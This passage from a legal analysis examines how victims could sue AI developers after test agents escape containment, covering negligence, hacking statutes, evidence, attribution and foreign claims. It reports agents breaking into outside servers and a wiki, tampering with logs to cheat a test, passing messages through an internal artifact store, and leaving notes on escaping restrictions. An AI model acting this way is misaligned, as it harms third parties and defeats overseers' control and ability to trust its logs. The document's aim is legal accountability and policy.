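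The main exception, called a special relationship, applies when the defendant botches a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. California's courts have allowed claims by a woman who lost an inheritance because a notary prepared a will badly, and by a restaurant whose landlord's builder finished late. Commercial fishermen can also sue over an oil spill that kills fish, though the tackle shops that serve them generally can't. New Jersey went further in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A railway fire had closed an airport terminal for 12 hours, and the court let an airline sue for lost income because it belonged to a class of victims the railway could have identified in advance. Few other courts have adopted this rule.

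The registry had no special relationship with the developer, whose test was not meant to benefit it. But its position differs somewhat from that of the Porter Ranch shops, because the agent entered the registry's own machines. In a footnote, Cuéllar left open whether the line-drawing problems persist "in cyberspace". They seem smaller for organisations whose machines an agent enters, since those organisations can be identified from access logs. The footnote cites *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group in negligence for financial losses after hackers stole their data. But the hospital group had collected that data from the employees, whereas an AI developer has usually had no dealings with the people its agent harms.

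Companies are unlikely to recover losses if no agent has entered their systems. After a series of wildfires, Californian property owners sued the utility PG&E because insurers had raised premiums across the region. According to the law firm Cravath, PG&E objected that the losses were purely economic and too remote from the fires, and the court rejected the complaint. A business whose cyber insurance premiums rise because of escaped agents would face the same objections.

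### Whether corrupted data is damaged property

The rule would not bar the registry's claim if its corrupted files counted as damaged property, because a claimant who proves property damage can also recover financial losses that follow from it. If the agent had overheated and destroyed a $3,000 server, the registry could claim for the server and for sales it lost while the server was down. It is much less clear that the registry could claim for the files and the resulting lost sales if the server survived and only the files were ruined.

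The question of whether lost data counts as physical damage has mostly come up in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut wiped programming from a company's computers, and a federal judge in Arizona decided that "physical damage" included the loss of their use and functionality. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a firm's database crashed during an update, and a California appeals court held that losing the information was not a direct physical loss because the storage equipment was unharmed. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so their decisions do not settle what a negligent stranger owes, but a California judge would probably start with *Ward*. The registry could reply that overwriting a file physically alters the disk that holds it.

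Data has more protection against people who take it deliberately. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court let an insurance agent sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, after a company cut off access to the electronic records on his leased computer. Conversion requires an intentional act, though, and again, the developer did not mean its agent to go near the registry. Copying data is a weaker basis for a property claim than corrupting it, because the owner still has the original.

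### Exposed personal records

The 2,000 employees have lost some privacy and perhaps nothing else so far, which may not be enough to claim damages in federal court. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that thousands of people whose credit files wrongly linked them to possible terrorists could not sue for damages, because the company had not sent those files to anyone and a risk of future harm was not enough. An employee whose record an agent copied has a better argument that they have already been harmed, and the argument is stronger if they have since suffered identity fraud.

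California's state courts do not have to follow the federal rule, and the state's Supreme Court has recently been more generous to plaintiffs over medical records. In a 2026 case against Illuminate Education, an education software company, it held that exposing such records to "a significant risk of unauthorized access or use" can be an injury even if nobody looks at them, as the law firm Duane Morris explains. But the decision interprets a medical confidentiality statute that binds organisations holding the records, and it doesn't create a claim against whoever breaks in.

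Ordinary negligence law has been less helpful. In *Moore v. Centrelake* (2022), summarised by Justia, patients sued a medical company over a data breach, alleging breach of contract, negligence and unfair competition. The state appeals court revived the contract and unfair competition claims but left the negligence claim dismissed under the economic loss rule. The registry's 2,000 employees have no contract with the developer, so negligence might be their main claim.

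The people whose data was exposed might do better to sue the registry. California's consumer privacy law allows claims of roughly $100 to $800 per person against a business whose poor security exposes certain sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers. For 2,000 people, that comes to between $200,000 and $1.6 million. Names, birth dates and addresses alone would not qualify, and a small registry might fall below the law's size thresholds. If the law does apply, these claims could cost the registry more than its other losses from the break-in, even though someone else's agent broke in.

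### Loss under the federal hacking statute

The CFAA avoids most of these difficulties by defining the losses it covers. "Damage" is anything that leaves data, programs or systems less intact or harder to use, so corrupted files qualify whether or not they are property. "Loss" means "any reasonable cost to any victim", according to govinfo's text of the Act. It includes the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service.

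Staff time can count as a loss under the CFAA, whereas most cyber insurance policies exclude ordinary salaries. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, included more than $6,000 that an organisation spent having three people restore its accounts and email and assess its firewall. The same court later held in *Brown Jordan v. Carmicle* (2017) that response costs count even if the service was never interrupted. According to LexBlog, two other federal circuits already followed that rule.

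Courts disagree about whether the cost of an investigation counts as a loss if the intruder did no technical harm. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court remarked that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. According to McCarthy's *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, some trial judges, particularly in New York and northern California, then began to reject claims based only on the cost of an investigation. The Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Denver, rejected that reading of the remark in January 2026. A pest control company had spent more than $5,000 investigating a rival's use of a stolen password, and the judges held that this was enough even without technical harm.

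McCarthy thinks the decision makes the test circular, because a claimant can create the loss by paying someone to look for it. He worries that platforms will use it against researchers and journalists whose access they dislike. His criticism has little bearing on the registry, which can point to corrupted files. It matters more to the owner of an account whose contents an agent only read. Such an owner could sue more confidently in Denver than in San Francisco, but even in Denver a detailed record would help. McCarthy cites *Sylabs v. Rose* (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed a claim for forensic analysis because the complaint described the analysis too vaguely.

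Sales lost after the service returns are harder to classify, since the definition covers revenue lost "because of interruption of service". The registry could cite *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated lost business and goodwill as economic damages that a CFAA claimant can recover. A developer would answer that, under *Van Buren*, the statutory definitions specify what a claimant can recover, which suggests a narrower reading. The cost of credit monitoring for the 2,000 employees is easier to classify as a loss. In *United States v. Janosko* (2011), a case about an inmate who reached the personal records of jail staff, the First Circuit decided that the cost of monitoring the staff's credit was not damage to a computer but did fall within the broader category of loss (opinion on FindLaw).

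### Compensation under California's statute

The CDAFA, California Penal Code *Section 502* (2024), gives the registry a firm right to recover the cost of checking its systems and data, even if it finds nothing wrong. The registry would have to prove the amount, and the model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1814* (2025), limits recovery to money "reasonably and necessarily spent".

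The statute does not define the wider phrase "damage or loss". The registry can therefore argue that it covers lost sales and refunds, but has no wording as clear as the CFAA's on interruption of service to rely on. The court can also award legal fees, which may help a small claimant more than a broader list of losses would.

Both statutes require the claimant to show, separately from intent, that the defendant was the one who accessed the computer. In August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, partly because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. An agent that escapes from an internal test has no customer, and the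 developer both sets its task and runs it, so the ruling may do little harm to the registry's case. The ruling does weaken the argument that an agent itself can be the hacker, because the judges read the CFAA as covering access by people, not by software tools.

### The registry's claim by each route

The table assumes the registry has proved everything else needed for each route, including intentional or knowing access where a statute requires it. A question mark means the answer is unsettled or depends on disputed facts.

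| Route | Incident response ($400,000) | Lost sales ($250,000) | Refunds ($150,000) | Exposed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | ? $350,000 if corrupted files are damaged property; otherwise nothing | ? Same condition; sales lost after the shutdown are harder to link to the damage | ? Same condition | ? Probably nothing |
| Strict liability | ? As in negligence, but only if this kind of harm is what makes the test abnormally dangerous | ? Same conditions | ? Same conditions | Probably nothing |
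| CFAA | $350,000 | $100,000 from the shutdown; ? the other $150,000 | ? Probably, if the registry owed them because of the shutdown | ? Probably the cost of credit monitoring |
| CDAFA | The cost of checking systems and data; ? probably the cost of restoring them | ? | ? | ? |
| Trespass to chattels | ? Probably the cost of restoring damaged systems | ? Probably $100,000 | ? | Nothing |
| The registry's cyber policy | ? Outside specialists, less the deductible | ? Usually the $100,000, after a waiting period | ? Depends on the wording | ? Usually the cost of notices and credit monitoring |

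Under the CFAA, the strongest part of the registry's claim is $350,000 + $100,000 = $450,000. Adding refunds would raise the claim to $600,000, and adding the later lost sales would raise it to $750,000. In negligence, the registry might recover as much as $750,000 or nothing, depending mainly on how the judge classifies a corrupted file. The registry is unlikely to recover the remaining $50,000 under any claim, because that money paid for better security than it had before. The registry can plead several claims together but can't collect twice for the same loss.

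Trespass to chattels requires harm to the computers or to the way they work. Under *Intel v. Hamidi*, a claimant can't count the money it spent on stopping the intruder as that harm. California's Supreme Court considered this reasoning circular, and McCarthy takes a similar view of it under the CFAA. The registry can show that its system was impaired, so it could probably recover the cost of repairs and the sales it lost while the system was down.

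The insurance cells all have question marks because a policy that requires a human attacker might not pay out at all. If it does, insurance is probably the quickest source of money for the clean-up. Cover for sales lost through damage to a company's reputation is usually an optional extra.

Two other routes don't fit the table well. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law would probably return none of the $800,000. Public nuisance is more promising in principle because the Restatement allows a specially injured claimant to recover economic losses when someone wrongfully harms a public resource. But a court would have to accept that a privately run registry is a public resource.

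### Customers of the registry

Suppose a software firm is unable for four days to download code it needs, misses a deadline and loses a $30,000 contract. The agent never touched the firm's computers. In negligence, the firm is in a similar position to the shops in Porter Ranch, and there are strong reasons to refuse its claim. If such claims were allowed and 10,000 of the registry's customers each lost $5,000, the developer would owe them $50 million for an intrusion that cost the registry $800,000. Those customers' own customers could then bring claims too.

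The CFAA is potentially wider, because its definition of loss refers to "any victim". In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that a claimant need not own the computer, particularly if it has rights to data stored there. That helps a programmer whose code the agent corrupted on the registry's servers. The firm that lost a contract would have to persuade a court that the break-in caused its loss directly enough. The $5,000 threshold would not stop that firm, or a customer with a smaller loss, because the Act adds together the losses of "1 or more persons" and the registry's costs alone exceed $5,000. The CDAFA allows fewer claimants, because they must own or lease the affected computer or data.

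A customer that downloads a malicious package planted by the agent is much better placed to recover its losses than one that only lost the use of the registry. If the package damages its machines, the customer can claim its clean-up costs much as the registry can, though it may have more trouble proving that the developer caused the damage. Customers that only lost the use of the registry can realistically seek a refund under their contract with it or claim on a cyber policy that covers supplier failures.

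### Proposals to widen recovery

Ramakrishnan calls the gap in negligence law a "remedial black hole". He imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and repeats intelligent-sounding market predictions, and a listener who acts on them loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks almost everyone would see a difference between this case and one in which a developer carelessly lost control of an AI model that defrauded people, but existing negligence law treats the two alike.

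He rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss, or even to avoid helping others commit fraud, because a programming teacher could then be sued whenever a pupil used the lessons to steal. His proposal covers only agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. For an agent that keeps entering someone's database, he suggests that courts use the CFAA to define the duty. The registry would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but not that it suffered property damage or that the developer intended to break in.

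Ramakrishnan offers several justifications. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against this sort of behaviour, and courts have created new torts before when the law lagged behind ordinary moral views, as they did for invasions of privacy. A developer is also more closely connected to its agent than an employer is to an employee, because it made the agent. His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let an outsider defrauded by an investment bank's employee sue the bank for negligent supervision, although a dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known about the employee's earlier behaviour. A victim of the July intrusion could make a similar argument about OpenAI's warning in May.

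The proposal seems strongest for organisations whose systems an agent enters. If courts also borrowed the CFAA's reference to "any victim", they would bring back the problem of the 10,000 customers, so they would need to set a limit. A developer could also point out that the CFAA bars suits over negligently designed software, and argue that judges should not use the same Act to allow such suits. A cautious judge might leave the change to legislators.

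Cuéllar explicitly invited California's Legislature to improve on the rule he applied. Public Justice, which helped represent the Porter Ranch businesses, writes in *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* that the decision "seemed to drip with regret". Cuéllar mentioned a Californian statute on oil spills as a possible model. It lets people who earn at least 25% of their income from activities that use natural resources claim lost profits from a spill without proving fault. A similar law for escaped agents could cover businesses that depend on a damaged registry for a set share of their income. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like the five-mile line at Porter Ranch, but legislators can set one more easily than judges can.

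## Whether victims can identify the source, prove the case and afford to sue

Every legal route requires the victim to know who broke in and be able to prove it. Hugging Face learned the source of its attack nine days after the agents first got into its servers. Although it is a technology company with its own security staff, it needed some luck to find out.

### From detection to attribution

In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July. According to Cameron, Delangue already suspected a leading AI lab when Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, because the attack was so sophisticated. But Hugging Face could not tell from its logs which models were responsible.

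On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but at first the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outsider's account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, so each company had held part of the evidence of where the attack came from.

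Smaller victims may wait much longer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the DseWiki episode only after outside researchers made it public in September. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history, which the owner of a nearly abandoned website is unlikely to do.

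The deadline for suing usually keeps running while a victim tries to identify the attacker. California lets a victim sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and add the name later, so not knowing who the attacker is doesn't normally extend the deadline. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), the state's Supreme Court made a narrow exception for defendants who deliberately hide their identity. A developer that finds out what its agent did and keeps quiet might fall within the exception, but one that doesn't know isn't hiding anything.

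A Doe suit also lets the victim subpoena hosting companies for account records. Those records may lead to another victim, because OpenAI's agents worked through other people's accounts and applications. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that even Hugging Face had to correct its description of the third parties involved, which it did on 30 July.

### Decisions a victim cannot postpone

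Since January 2026, California has generally required businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a data breach that exposed their sensitive personal information. Police can ask for a delay, but a business can't wait just because it doesn't know who was responsible. It should tell customers what the intruder accessed without naming a culprit, since naming the wrong company could lead to a defamation claim.

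A police report can also describe an unknown intruder. Hugging Face filed one before it knew the source, and The Record reported on 21 July that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw it. Prosecutors could continue even if it were withdrawn. The insurer also needs prompt notice, worded just as cautiously.

A victim's most urgent task is to copy its machines before rebuilding them, because rebuilding can destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in. Analysing the copies may be harder than expected. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety features blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A victim without the equipment or staff to do that would have to pay specialists.

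### The evidence and who holds it

The victim can usually prove the break-in and its cost from its own records. Most of the evidence about fault belongs to the developer.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs and copies of compromised machines | The victim | How the agent got in, what it did and what repairs were necessary |
| Run logs, including the agents' commands | The developer or outside evaluator | That this developer's agent was responsible |
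| The agents' recorded reasoning and messages | The developer or outside evaluator | What the agents were trying to do and whether they recognised a real target |
| Alerts and responders' notes | The developer or outside evaluator | What staff knew, and when |
| Safety reviews, approvals and internal messages | The developer | Which risks staff considered and which precautions they rejected |
| Account and network records | Cloud hosts and other services | The route from the test to the victim |

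The alerts could be especially useful against OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A claimant would want to read the on-call staff's notes and question the staff under oath. The episode is good evidence of carelessness, but much weaker evidence of the knowledge that the hacking statutes require.

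Run logs also need checking. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs in their efforts to cheat on the test. A victim's own logs are a useful check because the developer's staff never controlled them.

Future victims may have more trouble showing that an agent knew its target was real, because agents' written reasoning may become less informative. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

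### What the published reports leave out

OpenAI's technical report would help Hugging Face a great deal in proving its case. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. But the report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. The report also describes many security improvements since July, but California's Evidence Code generally prevents a claimant from using later precautions like these to prove earlier negligence.

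Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out the independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report identifies. The researchers took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7–13 July. They did not cover the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's investigation.

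According to the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), OpenAI originally allowed the investigators two days and gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which they used to read the enormous logs. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, found it slightly odd to have GPT models investigate a hack that GPT models had carried out. The investigators' report is still the best outside account of what the agents did, but a claimant would learn little from it about what managers knew or why they let the tests continue.

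Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many other organisations were affected. The company told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but the attorney general's office says OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) puts the number disclosed at 28. On either count, more than 50 remain undisclosed, though many of them may have harmed no one.

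The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, as Boone reported. In September it was still notifying organisations its models had affected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, so an organisation that has heard nothing may still have been affected.

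### Preservation demands and court-ordered disclosure

Anyone who expects to sue can write to the other side and ask it to keep relevant records. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI such a letter. It covered eleven classes of material, including records of earlier intrusions by any OpenAI agent, recommendations for extra safeguards, and notes in which an agent reportedly told future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, who may know about documents that outsiders would not think to request.

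A preservation letter makes later deletion harder to excuse, though it does not force a company to hand anything over. California courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, for example by telling jurors they may assume the evidence was unfavourable. Deletion before then may be innocent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk by OpenAI, lists the deletion of the agents' messages among the company's responses to an outage in early July. According to the technical report, OpenAI preserved the affected system's storage. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI copied the storage before deleting the messages, and a claimant's lawyer should ask whether it did.

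Public authorities can demand documents before suing. Alabama signed the August letter and then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But private victims generally have to file a lawsuit first. California has a procedure for preserving evidence before a suit, but victims may not use it to find out whom to sue.

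Once a suit is under way, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The developer will probably withhold some material as privileged. OpenAI describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, which could support a claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's unpublished work. A court might reject that claim. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even if it had not expected to be sued. Even where privilege applies, it does not protect the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for the logs.

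### Choosing a defendant

In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI both built the model and ran the test. When an outside organisation runs the test, the victim has to work out what the developer and the tester each controlled.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began such a test on 25 July. Agents had to break into three simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. The institute gave them internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the safeguards against hacking. It told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the open internet. Three days later, its staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models.

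If one of the agents had damaged a real software project during the test, the project's maintainer could have blamed the institute for giving the agent internet access and vague instructions, or the model's developer for supplying the model without adequate conditions.

An American maintainer would struggle to sue the institute in American courts, because foreign governments are usually immune there. An exception covers some torts committed in the United States, but in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) a federal appeals court refused to apply it to spyware that Ethiopia had allegedly put on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong took place abroad. An American developer such as OpenAI would have no such immunity. Its best defence would be that the institute designed and supervised the test. The maintainer could answer that a developer can insist on safe conditions before it agrees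 to lower a model's safeguards. OpenAI said after the test that it would review how it assesses requests to lower safeguards.

Private evaluators are easier to sue. In another test, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test and left them connected. Their fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into a stranger's website. Irregular is the natural defendant because it made the mistake. OpenAI might share responsibility if it chose the firm carelessly or knew that the firm's test environment was unsafe.

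When two developers may be responsible, a victim can often sue both. In California, defendants who are jointly responsible in negligence for the same harm are each liable for all of the victim's recoverable economic damages, so the victim can collect from whichever can pay. In the British test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public, so a victim might not know which lab's agent had caused the harm. *Summers v. Tice* (1948) could help in that situation. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each of the two to prove that he had not fired that pellet. A court could similarly require each of two careless developers to prove that its agent did not cause the harm.

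A cloud host that only rented out a machine is a poor target for a lawsuit. In the July attack, the agents exploited a Modal customer's application that required no login, and Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform. The customer may have been careless, but it was also a victim of the attack, so suing it would be hard to justify.

### Why victims may not sue

On 31 July Delangue said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that Hugging Face would not take legal action for now (Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026)). Bot Mutiny reported that the founder of LASST, which sued instead, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to unspecified "structural reasons".

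The companies' commercial ties are one likely reason. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face now has access to OpenAI's restricted cyber tools. Klonick (2026) calls this kind of remedy "a sales funnel" in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers to use its platform, and some might hesitate to do business with a company that sues one of them. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security, including the flaws the agents exploited. Delangue may also prefer cooperation. He has called for defenders to have powerful models with fewer restrictions, and a precedent that made developers liable could discourage companies from releasing such models.

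Other victims may not sue because of the cost. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even if they win. The software registry's strongest claim under the CFAA, for example, was worth $450,000. If a trial would cost the registry $1 million and it had a 60% chance of winning, its expected award would be 0.6 × $450,000 = $270,000, far less than the cost. If winning also guaranteed it all its legal fees under the CDAFA, its expected recovery would be 0.6 × $1.45 million = $870,000, still less than the cost. Even with the fee award, it would need a 69% chance of winning to break even. An early settlement would be much cheaper, but a developer that knows these figures can make a low offer.

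Someone who lost $1,500 of working time could try small claims court. In California, individuals can claim up to $12,500 there and companies up to $6,250. The parties normally appear without lawyers. The claimant can't demand the developer's internal records in advance, so this route works best if the developer has already admitted the intrusion in writing.

### Reporting duties, burdens of proof and class actions

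Victims would benefit most from a rule that a developer must promptly tell every organisation its agents have entered. Data breach laws mostly bind the business that held the data, not whoever broke in. Salib points out that no general duty requires AI companies to disclose incidents like these. He and Frazier, crediting a researcher at LawAI, agree that state reporting laws probably don't cover them either. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers must report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act also exempts these reports from public records requests, so a victim might never see one.

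The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress unveiled the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would require large developers to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down. The bill would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, so it would not cover a start-up testing a powerful open-weight model. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, and prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and liability for harm to third parties.

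OpenAI promised its own reporting framework in September, although some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary one would be enough, according to Fortune. Their doubts seem reasonable, because although OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection, it did not publicly disclose the DseWiki episode until others had found it. Even a compulsory duty to report would not help until the developer noticed the intrusion, so it should come with a duty to monitor tests and keep the logs.

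Shifting the burden of proof would help a victim who knows which developer to sue but can't see its records. Besides letting juries infer fault from an agent's behaviour, a legislature could require courts to presume that a developer was careless if it failed to keep logs or refused to produce them. This narrower rule would do little harm to developers with good records. It would not help a victim who doesn't know whose agent attacked them.

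Class actions work well for small losses if enough people have suffered them. Claimants harmed by the same test and the same containment failures would have important questions in common, and many of these claimants could be identified from the developer's logs. But if 2,000 website owners each lost $1,500, a lawyer taking 30% of the $3 million would earn $900,000 for winning a case that might cost $1 million to bring. With 20,000 owners, the fee would be $9 million. The four accounts OpenAI's agents entered during the Hugging Face attack are far too few for a class, so their owners would have to rely on a public authority, a small claims court or a voluntary payment from OpenAI.

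## Victims outside the United States

Organisations outside the United States that are harmed by an escaped agent can sue at home or in the United States. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's agents reached are in Germany and Australia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed the agents' edits to the German wiki DseWiki until late August. In June the agents entered an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. They did not reach individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

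### Suing in California or at home

A foreign victim, even a foreign government, can sue OpenAI in California, where the company has its headquarters. The CFAA covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. In 2024 the Irish airline Ryanair won a CFAA verdict against Booking.com in Delaware, but the judge overturned it the next year because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 of loss.

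OpenAI might ask the court to send the case abroad. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued a Californian company over heart valves. California's Supreme Court upheld an order pausing the cases so that the families could sue in Scandinavia, even though the evidence about the valves' design was in California. The company had to accept the Scandinavian courts' authority, make its documents available and pay any final judgment. A victim that lost this argument should ask for the same conditions, because they would remove most of the difficulty of enforcing a foreign judgment.

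Germany's code of civil procedure lets a claimant bring a tort case where the harm occurred, even against a company from outside the EU. English and Australian courts can hear similar cases if the claimant suffered damage there, though an English claimant normally needs permission to serve the papers abroad. In all three countries the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, which helps a victim of modest means with a strong case but makes a doubtful case riskier to bring.

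A victim that sues at home can still get evidence from the United States. Under section 1782 of Title 28, a federal court may order a company in its district to produce documents for a foreign case. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004) that the foreign case need only be "within reasonable contemplation". A German victim could therefore request OpenAI's alerts and run logs before suing, which American victims generally can't do. But the judge has discretion to refuse and may prefer to leave the matter to the German court.

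### Which country's law applies

German courts choose the applicable law under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted. If an OpenAI agent corrupts files on a machine in Munich, German law governs whether OpenAI must pay and for what.

Article 4 of Rome II is harder to apply when the victim rents servers in another country. If an agent corrupts files that a Munich company keeps in a Dublin data centre, the damage to the files occurs in Ireland, but the company pays for the repairs in Germany. Article 4 disregards where indirect consequences occur, so a judge might treat the repair bill as an indirect consequence and apply Irish law. The company could argue that it lost the use of its files in Munich, or rely on an exception for cases with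 a manifestly closer connection to another country. Rome II also excludes most privacy claims, so each country uses its own rules to decide which law governs them.

German law might suit a victim better than California's. A Californian judge may well decide that corrupted files are not damaged property, but an appeals court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting data from a disk can damage the disk owner's property. A victim that rents its server would need another argument, because it does not own the disk. German law also allows claims for damages when someone breaks a criminal law that protects the victim, such as the ban on altering other people's data. That offence requires intent, but German courts find intent if the defendant recognised a result as possible and accepted it. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July after agents had got out, which is better evidence of this kind of intent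 than of the intentional access the CFAA requires. OpenAI could reply that its staff trusted the safeguards to hold, which would make them only negligent.

Australian courts apply the law of the place where the tort happened, which may be California. In *Voth v Manildra Flour Mills* (1990), Australian companies blamed an accountant in Missouri for careless tax work. The High Court, Australia's highest court, held that the alleged tort happened in Missouri, where the accountant had done the work. An Australian judge could likewise apply Californian negligence law to a careless test in California, although the victim would argue that a break-in happens where the server is.

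### Enforcing a foreign judgment

A victim that wins a judgment at home can collect from assets OpenAI itself owns in that country, but normally not from a local subsidiary's money, which belongs to the subsidiary. To reach assets in California, the victim must ask a court there to recognise the judgment. No treaty requires the court to do so, but under a California statute, courts generally recognise final foreign judgments for money. The statute excludes fines and penalties, and the California court must refuse recognition if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant.

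The jurisdiction requirement could block a victim whose only connection with the developer is the break-in. American courts usually ask whether the defendant deliberately directed its conduct at the place where the claimant sued, and OpenAI did not send its agents to Germany. If OpenAI ignored a German lawsuit and lost by default, it could raise this objection in California. If it instead appeared in the German court and argued the merits, it would generally lose the right to object.

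The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which binds the EU and Britain, would do little for these victims even if the United States ratified it. Its rule for torts covers only physical injury and damage to tangible property, and applies only if the harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment. Suing in California therefore looks safer for most foreign victims, and they can ask the court there to apply their own country's law if it is more favourable.

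### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products, expressly including software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it.

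Several rules in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive would suit a claim over an AI agent. According to its explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and may not have to enforce a judgment in the United States. The three-year deadline for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, whom to sue.

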